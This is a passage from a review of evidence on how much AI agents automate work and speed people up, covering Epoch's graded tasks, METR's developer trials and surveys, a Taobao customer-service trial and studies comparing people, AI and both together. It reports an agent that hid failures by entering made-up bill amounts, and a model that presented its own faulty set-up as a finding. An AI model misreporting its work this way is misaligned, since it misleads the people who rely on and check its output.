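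Upwork's scoring deals with part of this problem. Expert freelancers wrote between 5 and 20 criteria for each job and marked some as critical, and an agent had to meet every critical one for the job to count as complete. So a report that meets 19 out of 20 criteria can fail because of a single wrong conclusion, even though an average over the rubric would give it 95%.

#### Why Epoch rejected the work

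One such error in the October round would have misled a reader who had not checked the set-up. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on how much text they could process too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do.

Other faults were more a matter of style. Claude Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but crammed so much information into a chart that it no longer communicated well, while Epoch's designer made a simple one. Models generally did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at tasks where they had to infer a pattern from examples or decide what mattered.

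In November, Hong found similar weaknesses in models doing research tasks. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. This agrees with METR's tests that month, in which researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. If that is typical, a company can't safely replace the human check by asking the same model whether its work is good enough.

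Even within this study, whether the AI's work was good enough depended on the standard. Two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as Epoch would expect from a contractor, but not as well as it expects from an employee. A company that would normally buy this analysis from outside might reasonably count the task as automated.

#### How far the results reach

Epoch's score of zero tasks depends partly on which tasks it kept. Before the October results, Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Hong and colleagues report that Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. Removing the task is sensible if the aim is to track progress on work that AI cannot yet do, but the remaining list then leaves out at least one task on which AI had succeeded. If a test drops every task that AI masters, its results will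 always make automation look distant.

The 17-point gap also calls for some caution. If the November round had 11 tasks, as the October one did, the gap could come from just two tasks that one model did almost perfectly and the other failed almost completely. But Claude's average rose by 17 points from the October round to the November one, while the average for OpenAI's leading model stayed at 65%. If the two rounds are comparable, the newer Claude model improved a great deal at this work. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its score on Epoch's index also rose, from 166 to a record 174. Claude's progress therefore showed up in the index, but the index did not separate Claude from a competitor that was much weaker on Epoch's tasks.

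Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of freelance projects and on none of Epoch's 11 tasks. Luck is unlikely to explain the gap, because a model with a 41.3% chance on each of 11 independent tasks would fail all of them only about once in 350 tries. The tasks and the standards must differ. Many freelance projects have a fixed brief and a recognisable product, whereas Epoch's tasks include deciding which experiment is worth running. A client may also accept competent work that an employer with a house style would send back.

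Epoch's graders know that style better than any outsider could, so they can judge whether the work is usable at Epoch better than whether it is usable elsewhere. Another research group might have accepted the cluttered chart, but probably not the misread experiment. A list of the errors behind each rejection is therefore more informative than the rejection rate, because readers can decide which errors would matter in their own work.

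### First attempts and finished work

Most professionals revise their work too. A junior researcher's first draft might fail Epoch's rubric, and a freelancer's accepted delivery may be the third version. None of these tests measures how often people would succeed with a first attempt and no feedback. METR's 68% is the closest to such a measure, but it is for finished solutions.

Letting an agent respond to comments would probably raise its success rate considerably. As METR observed in 2025, some faults are easy to correct with a short remark, such as telling the agent that it forgot the documentation. A person who writes one such remark and accepts the next version spends far less time than someone who repairs the code by hand. But the agent has still had help, because the person had to read the work closely enough to notice what was missing. To measure this help, researchers would have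 to count the rounds of comments and time the person who makes them.

The standards may also change. Much documentation and tidy formatting exists to help other people understand and extend the code later. METR says these qualities might matter less when AI systems maintain the code, since they type faster and remember more. It considers this somewhat unlikely, because large projects benefit from being well organized whoever maintains them. Maintainers may also become more lenient or more demanding as agents write and review a larger share of the code, which would change acceptance rates even if the agents stayed the same.

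## Experiments and surveys on how much AI speeds people up

An AI can save its user time even if its work falls short of an employer's standard, and it may save very little if its work is good enough but takes the user an hour to check. Tests of AI working alone don't measure how much time its users save, so researchers also time people at work with and without AI.

### What a randomised trial identifies

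In METR's trials, a simulated coin flip decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Chance makes the two groups of tasks about equally hard on average, so with enough tasks, a difference in working time reflects the effect of AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, define the effect as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

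If S is −20%, tasks take 20% less time with AI, which means people work 25% faster, not 20%. Someone who works at three times the speed needs 67% less time.

Strictly, S is the effect of allowing developers to use AI, whether or not they use it. They didn't use it in about 16% of the AI-allowed tasks whose screen recordings METR labelled.

S also doesn't measure how much of the work the AI did. If a two-hour task takes 90 minutes with AI, the developer may have written all the code with the help of autocomplete, or an agent may have done the whole task in five minutes and the developer spent the other 85 checking it.

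### Early experiments with assistants

The first large workplace studies of generative AI tested tools that could only assist. In one study, reported by Quartz, a tool suggested chat replies to customer support staff at a software company, who could use or ignore them. Staff productivity rose by 14 to 15% on average and by 34% among novices, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises three field experiments with coding assistants at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 firm. Across 4,867 developers, AI raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and less experienced developers again gained the most.

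These gains are fairly typical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review in which productivity usually rose by 20 to 60% in controlled studies and by 15 to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. But *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* notes that this literature covers code completion and chatbots, not agents. A person stayed involved throughout, so the results are evidence only about what AI does with human help.

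Becker and colleagues also doubt some of the outcome measures. Several field experiments counted lines of code, saved changes or pull requests. A developer who splits one change into two pull requests doubles the count without doing more work, and AI may encourage this. Laboratory experiments avoid the problem by giving everyone the same task, but the task can be unrealistic. In one well-known experiment, developers using AI were 56% faster at building a very basic web server to pass tests they could see, and the AI's training data probably included a lot of similar code. There is little agreement on what to measure instead. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, counted 187 indicators of productivity across studies of coding assistants, while a single study typically uses five.

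A later trial tested whether better models make people faster. Merali (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, randomly gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either no AI or one of 13 language models. Each additional year of model progress cut the time for a task by about 8%. METR originally estimated that the time horizon of the best models doubles every seven months, which means it more than triples in a year. The two rates needn't conflict, because tasks in the trial took about 26 minutes, and a better model does little to shorten the time a person spends reading the instructions, writing prompts and copying answers.

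Participants were paid a fixed $15 for acceptable work, so their basic earnings per minute measure their speed. AI raised these earnings by 83 cents a minute on analysis and writing tasks. On tasks that required several steps with other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the gain was only 18 cents a minute and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Merali cautions that participants had only a text chatbot with limited access to tools. They had to carry out most of those steps themselves, whereas an agent could do them for the person.

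### The slowdown of early 2025

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* notes that the word "uplift" presupposes that AI helps, but AI slowed developers down in METR's first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

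The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI. Before starting, they expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea which tasks would be long, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times. Some found working with AI less tiring, and they may have mistaken less effort for less time.

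Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. This is consistent with METR's test of an agent working alone on issues from the same trial, where every solution METR staff read needed repair.

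The setting probably made the slowdown worse. Work in both groups went through the projects' usual review, which is stricter than automatic tests. Developers also lost more time on issues they knew well, where they had little to gain from a tool that lacked their unwritten knowledge of the project. In the customer support study, by contrast, novices gained most because they had the most to learn from the suggestions.

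The size of the slowdown is uncertain, because the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the developers' own forecasts suggested that the AI-allowed tasks were slightly harder by chance, and METR adjusted for that. METR also examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed, while six, including unfamiliarity with Cursor and the choice of statistical method, probably did not. The result is good evidence about these developers and these tools, but even in early 2025 it was weak evidence about beginners or new projects. The models are now several generations old, so the result is historical.

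### The late-2025 trial and its missing tasks

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them smaller and newer. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
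|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Taken at face value, the later estimates suggest that AI had gone from slowing developers down to speeding them up a little, though both are also consistent with no effect. But METR (2026) called the new data an unreliable signal and thinks the true time saving was probably larger, mainly because of which developers and tasks were missing from the data.

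Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among participants, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, though the share of tasks held back is unknown. One said they avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Some also left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one developer completed none of those tasks. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

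Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the time saving it measures. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that would each take two hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, which an agent can do almost alone. The saving across all ten tasks is 22%, but if the developer withholds those two because they would be painful to do by hand, the trial will measure 5%.

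The bias exists only if developers can tell which tasks AI would shorten. A reanalysis of the public data suggests that they can to some extent, although the first trial gives reason to doubt it. The reanalysis, a blog post by TFD (2026) titled *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. For tasks on which developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, the estimated saving was 12%, compared with 5% for the rest. Savings also varied by developer, with the largest estimated at 25%.

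TFD then assumed that half the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled the high end of those observed, which gave a time saving of about 20%. TFD stresses that this figure is rough, and no statistical method can recover data that nobody collected. TFD also tried several cut-offs, chose one that made the two kinds of task look different, and did not report uncertainty. The true saving could still be higher than 20%. Cutting a task from twenty hours to two saves 90%, far more than the high end of what was observed, and if people withhold such tasks from a trial, the trial can't show how common they are.

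### Why the design weakens as AI does more alone

The problem will tend to get worse as agents improve. In the example, suppose a new agent can do four of the ten tasks almost alone instead of two. The true saving rises from 22% to 39%, but if the developer now withholds all four, the trial still measures 5%. Developers are most likely to withhold the tasks AI can complete alone, so such a trial could show no change while AI autonomy improves rapidly.

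Timing tasks also becomes difficult. Some developers in the second trial worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Suppose a developer supervises three agents for an hour, and each finishes a task that would have taken an hour by hand. Recording an hour for every task would show no time saved, although the developer has done three hours' work in one. Recording only the minutes spent attending to each task would be more accurate, but few people can report these reliably when they switch between tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, report that more than 10% of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week.

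Speedup can't be measured for tasks that people couldn't do without AI, because there is no unassisted time to compare with. In *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on the development of an AI system, staff rated about 29% of their tasks in one category and 35% in another as infeasible without AI.

METR is considering several other designs, each with a drawback. People might agree to work without AI for a while if experiments were shorter and better paid, but these experiments get more expensive as the work without AI takes longer. Giving everyone the same fixed task prevents developers from choosing what to submit, but makes the experiment less realistic. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would remove the temptation to withhold particular tasks, but even more developers might refuse to join.

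Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) thought a ban on AI would be hard to enforce, so in *(Im)Paired Programming* they compared two kinds of AI instead of including a group without it. They had 54 computer science students build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their code or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but they did much worse on questions about their own code, especially if they had pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically. Gaining speed this way may make people less able to check the result. The study can't show how either group would compare with people who have no AI.

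### Trials in which an agent does the work

Few randomised trials have let an agent take over whole tasks. Alibaba ran the largest one covered in this report on its shopping platform Taobao in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 customer service chats from the trial, handled by 647 workers. The company assigned some workers to supervise an AI agent that dealt with standardised requests, while they continued to answer other customers themselves. A supervisor could take over a chat at any time, and monitoring software passed one to the supervisor when the agent seemed to be struggling or the customer seemed annoyed.

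Chats became 3.2% shorter overall, and 16.8% shorter among the standardised requests that the agent could take on. The average conceals very different outcomes, which Wang and colleagues estimated by matching each chat the agent started with a similar one that a person handled throughout:

| What happened | Share of agent's chats | Change in duration | Change in customer rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
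| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Supervisor chose to take over | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |
| Software flagged a technical problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change |
| Software flagged an unhappy customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |

All the time saved came from the third of chats that the AI agent completed alone. When a person had to step in, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. Customers whose chats the agent finished were no more likely to come back about the same issue within a week, so the agent seems to have solved their problems about as often as people do, even though customers liked it less. These comparisons are less certain than the overall result because the chats that needed help were not chosen at random. The agent may have finished the easy ones, and matching can't fully correct for that.

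The labour saved could also be greater than the reduction in chat duration, because a worker may spend almost no time on a chat that the agent finishes. Workers with an agent also handled their other chats 1.8% faster and received slightly better ratings for them, apparently because they had more attention to spare. Those chats made up 94% of the total, so I roughly calculate that they account for more than half of the overall saving, even though the agent took no part in them.

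A much smaller study shows how an agent can slow people down. Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, observed four engineers who program industrial robots. On two days eight weeks apart, each engineer did some tasks with an agent and others without. They finished 14 of 21 tasks in time without the agent, but only 4 of 21 with it. The engineers asked the agent to make even trivial changes, such as adding a comma, and each time it rewrote large parts of the code, often spoiling a good first answer. They did as well with the agent as without it only when generating highly repetitive code.

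The company's data had to stay on its own server, so the agent ran on GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model far behind the best available. The study had only four engineers, most of them inexperienced with AI, so its results don't generalise. The researchers had previously shown that a language model could perform key steps of several of these tasks, yet the agent did worst on the tasks closest to that earlier work. An AI's success at isolated steps is therefore a poor guide to how much time it will save people who have to fit those steps into a larger job. More evidence on agents will come from a trial in which employees of a large consulting firm train their own. It will run until July 2027, according to the AEA RCT Registry's *Creating AI Coworkers* (2026).

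### Faster work and more valuable work

Even a perfect measurement of the time saved would not show how much more people achieve. When AI makes some tasks quicker, people do more of them, and METR (2026) shows that the answer then depends on whose list of tasks one uses.

In METR's example, an engineer spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer finishes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each activity and now produces four documents and eight pull requests a day.

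- The old list, four of each, used to take eight hours and would now take six. That is an uplift of 8/6, or 33%.
- The new list takes eight hours now and would have taken twelve before. That is an uplift of 12/8, or 50%.

The increase in value lies between the two, if the engineer divides the time sensibly and knows how much AI helps with each activity. The old list leaves out the benefit of doing more of the work that now takes less time, while the new list overstates the benefit because it includes pull requests that weren't worth an hour each before.

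The range widens quickly as AI gets better at one part of the job. If a pull request once took five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 67% on the old list of tasks and 200% on the new one. Under METR's assumption about how the engineer values the two products, the gain in value is 124%. An agent that completes long projects alone widens the range further. METR calls a low-value project that people take on only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task".

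Data on software output suggest that AI tools increase the amount of code developers write more than the amount of software they release. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers. With autocomplete, developers saved 40% more changes to their code. Adding interactive agents raised the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents raised it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. App marketplaces gained a moderate number of new apps, but total app use did not grow.

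This was not a randomised trial, and developers may adopt a new tool just before a busy project. That could inflate all the figures, but it wouldn't easily explain why the increase shrinks so much between code and finished software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the steps people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means each is a poor replacement for the other. If writing code takes almost no effort but a person still has to decide what to build, test it and release it, those steps will limit output.

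### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders, and asked separately about AI's effect on the value and speed of their work. The questions included how long it would have taken them, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's, and how many copies of themselves, without AI, their team would need to replace them. Depending on the question, the median respondent reported producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI. The median reported speedup was threefold.

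METR expected the speed estimates to be higher than the value estimates because of "Cadillac tasks", which add little value, such as making an interactive dashboard that a research project hardly needs. METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. Respondents also looked back and ahead on one of the value questions, giving median estimates of 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and 2.5 times for March 2027.

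A threefold gain in speed would mean 67% less time, far more than the 4 to 18% reduction that METR had measured a few months earlier. Newer models, different people, the tasks missing from the trial and overestimation could each explain part of the gap. The developers in the early-2025 trial thought AI had saved them 20% of their time when it had made them take 19% longer, an error of about 40 percentage points. A shift towards quicker tasks can't explain that error, because the developers had chosen the tasks before these were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. The survey's figure of 1.3 for March 2025 is close to the 1.25-times speed-up those developers thought they had, whereas METR measured a slowdown.

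The sample is another reason for doubt, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have unusually strong views on AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier error and corrected for it, though they may have corrected too much or just do different work. Two of the value questions also should have produced roughly equivalent answers but did not.

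METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It found two others' claims suspicious and had too little information to judge another two. The seventh seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value.

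The typical survey answer could still be right, and METR considers averages of this size plausible. Comparing the surveys with experiments is also partly unfair, because most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys are from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more alone. The early-2025 trial is the only study METR knows of that measured both perceived and actual speed in the same people, and nobody has repeated the comparison with the agents people use now.

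METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, but answers varied widely, and employees have little reason to pay for a benefit that goes mostly to their employer. METR suggests also asking employers, and paying some participants the price they name to go without AI for a month. This would measure the reluctance to work without AI that spoiled the late-2025 trial, because a developer who hates working without it would name a high price instead of dropping out.

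## Studies that compare people alone, AI alone and both together

Most productivity trials compare people who have AI with people who don't, so they don't measure what the AI could have done by itself. In a study with three conditions, or arms, a person does the tasks alone, an AI does them alone, and a person does them with the AI. Because the tasks and the success standard stay the same, this design separates assistance from autonomous completion more directly than any other.

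Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, define two gains that such a study can measure:

- Gain over the person: Δ_H = E[T − Y_H]
- Gain over the AI: Δ_A = E[T − Y_A]

Here T is the result the person and the AI achieve together on a task, Y_H and Y_A are the results the person and the AI would each achieve alone, and E is the average over tasks.

Suppose a person answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, an AI answers 80, and the two together answer 70. Together they get 10 more right than the person alone and 10 fewer than the AI alone. A trial that didn't test the AI alone would show that the AI helps the person, but not that the AI would do better without the person.

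A person and an AI together can easily score lower than the AI alone when the person makes the final decision. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, both are right on 48, only the AI on 32, only the person on 12, and neither on 8. If the person settles every disagreement by tossing a coin, they will get about half of the 44 questions on which only one of them is right, for a total of about 70. To match the AI's 80, they would have to choose the right answer on 32 of those 44 questions, or 73%. They could do that by always accepting the AI's answer, so their judgement improves the score only if they can tell fairly reliably when the AI is wrong.

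### Medical advice for the public

The gap between an AI's score and its users' score can be wide. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios to imagine themselves in, such as a student's sudden, severe headache. Participants listed the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches and their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

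| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the people with AI, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one roughly 45% of the time.

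In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66 to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model. The researchers read 30 conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important details, and only seven of those users supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

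More than half of the loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Users listed an average of 1.3 in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the relevant ones.

The first loss comes partly from a difference between the tasks. Doctors had written the scenarios, so the models working alone received a complete and orderly description, while the users had to decide what to mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap" and notes that doctors normally close it by taking a patient's history. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the doctor's diagnosis after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final one in 66 cases. The models' 95% is therefore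 evidence that they could diagnose a written case alone, but not that they could diagnose a person who doesn't know which symptoms matter.

*Measuring Human-AI and AI-AI Teams in Multi-turn Layout Creation* (2026) reports a similar result outside medicine. Teams of a person and an AI ended up further from a target layout than teams of two AIs. Nearly all of the difference was in the proportions of individual elements, which are hard to describe in words.

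The medical trial ran from August to October 2024, so its models are now several generations old. The researchers also added the AI-alone arm after registering their plan. Newer models may ask better questions, but a test without people would be a poor way to find out. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI-simulated patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, and their scores on a scenario were unrelated to how well real people did on it.

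### When experts overrule the AI

Even doctors, who know which symptoms matter, often do worse with an AI than the AI does alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Their median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians in a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but showed no clear advantage over the AI alone.

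Khosravi and Huo found the same order in older data from radiologists and dermatologists. They reanalysed 8,723 judgements of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings, and scored how close each stated probability was to the truth. In all six, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians alone and worse than the AI alone, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

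In a dermatology study, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 questions each, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources and let them change their answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers, although they also abandoned 23 right ones.

Based on the published counts, the AI's own answers were right in about 87.5% of the same 736 decisions, so the physicians' accuracy rose 12 points with the AI's help but remained 5 points below the AI's. In 219 decisions, either the physician or the AI was right at first, but not both. The physicians' final answers were right in 64% of these, compared with 78% if they had always sided with the AI.

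The AI's citations affected whether physicians accepted its answers. When the AI was wrong and the physician had at first been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. In this study, checking the AI's sources, as a careful user should, made both its right and its wrong answers more persuasive.

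### Which tasks gain and which lose

These medical results fit an older and broader pattern. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which tested people alone, AI alone and both together. To compare results across different measures, they expressed each one as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

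People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. A little of that loss could be a statistical artefact, because the higher of two noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

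Results differed by type of task. In decision tasks, where participants chose from a fixed set of options, the combination scored 0.27 lower than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it scored 0.19 higher. That gain could be due to chance, since only 34 of the 370 results came from creation tasks, but the difference between the two types was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often has routine parts that a person can leave to the AI, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between their answers.

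Whether the person or the AI was better alone mattered even more. The combination gained 0.46 when the person was better and lost 0.54 when the AI was. One research team had used the same procedure for several tasks, including spotting fake hotel reviews and identifying birds in pictures, with an AI that was 73% accurate at both. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The coin-toss example suggests another reason, which is that the further ahead the AI is, the more often a person has to side with it just to match its score alone.

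Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI that classify or predict, so they are out of date as evidence about today's models. The same team's October 2026 update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI and finds much the same. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. AI agents searched for the studies and extracted the data with only small human checks, which adds some risk of error. The 0.35 figure depends on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because more than nine in ten did not include a score for the AI alone.

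People and AI together did better in experiments where they handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the earlier explanation, since a person who does a separate part can contribute without overruling the AI.

### Agents in professional work

Agents can do whole jobs, so researchers can compare how people and agents work as well as their results. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. The freelancers charged about $25 per task on average. The researchers could estimate costs for two of the agent set-ups, at $0.94 and $2.39 per task.

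People and agents followed similar steps but used different tools. Agents wrote programs for almost everything, even design work that people did by eye. They also hid some failures. One agent that could not read scanned bills entered made-up but plausible amounts in a spreadsheet, and a person would have had to check the amounts against the bills to notice.

About a quarter of the freelancers chose to use AI. Those who used it for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those without AI, and those who handed over the whole task worked 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the result. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because, judging from the percentages, only about three people handed over a whole task, and they may have been less skilled to begin with.

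In one data analysis task, the agent failed because it could not navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, the agent produced a correct result and finished the analysis 68.7% faster than the person working alone. This shows that a small contribution from a person can turn an agent's complete failure into a success, though a single case cannot show how common this is.

Expert feedback had a similar effect on the freelance jobs that Upwork used to test agents. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UpBench*, gave each agent one more attempt at jobs it had failed, with comments from an expert:

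| Agent's model | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% |

This gain over the AI alone is probably larger than an ordinary client would achieve. The experts commented on each criterion in the grading list, so they told the agent what it had got wrong, and some jobs might have passed on a second attempt without comments. The study also didn't score freelancers' work on the same list. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (2026) didn't test people alone either, but it found that 20 experts using agents did better on office tasks than agents alone at every level of difficulty.

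In *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared people alone, AI alone and both together, and the combination did best. The coding tasks had vague requirements, diagrams to interpret and poorly documented old code, and they involved a lot of tedious programming. Each of 45 students and recent graduates did two tasks alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They passed 18.9% of the tasks alone and 31.1% with Copilot. Copilot alone passed 0.67%.

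Luo and colleagues designed the tasks to produce this result. They kept a type of task only if a baseline model solved at most 5% of its versions and several leading models each solved at most 10%, so a large gain over the AI alone was almost guaranteed. The models date from July 2025, and the researchers expect newer agents to solve some of the tasks alone. The study shows that people can add a great deal to an agent's work, but it doesn't measure how often agents need that help in real projects.

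### Why one score cannot replace another

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Both | Gain over person | Gain over AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a medical condition | about 45% | 95% | under 34.5% | about −10 | about −60 |
| Physicians' written cases | 74% | 92% | 76% | +2 | −16 |
| Dermatology questions | 71% | about 87.5% | 83% | +12 | −5 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
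| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 |
| Vague coding tasks | 19% | 0.7% | 31% | +12 | +30 |

AI raised people's scores by 12 to 14 points on the dermatology questions, the hotel reviews and the coding tasks. Alone, it scored from under 1% to nearly 88% on these tasks, so a forecaster who knew only the uplift could not have guessed how well the AI would do by itself. Even a very large uplift can understate what AI can do alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, but the models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

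An AI's performance alone is just as poor a guide to uplift. People using models that, on their own, named a relevant condition 95% of the time did worse than people using a web search, while an agent that failed almost every coding task alone raised people's pass rate by nearly two-thirds. Neither the AI's score alone nor people's score with its help sets a minimum or maximum for the other. In principle, people could always match the AI by giving it the whole task and accepting every answer, but then the AI would be doing the task alone.

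A company that has people and agents work together usually records only their joint result. Khosravi and Huo propose redoing one random sample of tasks with the person alone and another with the agent alone. The company would sample more heavily where the missing result is hard to predict, where redoing the task is cheap, and where the comparison with the joint result is harder to settle. In simulations where one comparison was much harder to settle than the other, their method detected that the combination beat both alternatives in 77% of runs, compared with 65% for a standard method at the same cost. It did worse than the standard method when the two comparisons were equally hard. Redoing a task without AI usually costs far more than running an agent again, so companies will probably find it harder to measure the gain over the person alone than the gain over the agent alone.

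## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies are among the few employers that publish figures on how much their agents do alone. These figures matter for forecasting because the companies' staff do AI research, the work whose automation forecasters watch most closely. If agents could already do this research alone, it would probably show at these companies first, because their staff use AI heavily and have models that nobody outside has. In mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and one in ten used more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

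The main weakness of this evidence is that the companies choose the definitions, do most of the judging and sell the models.

### How often people step in

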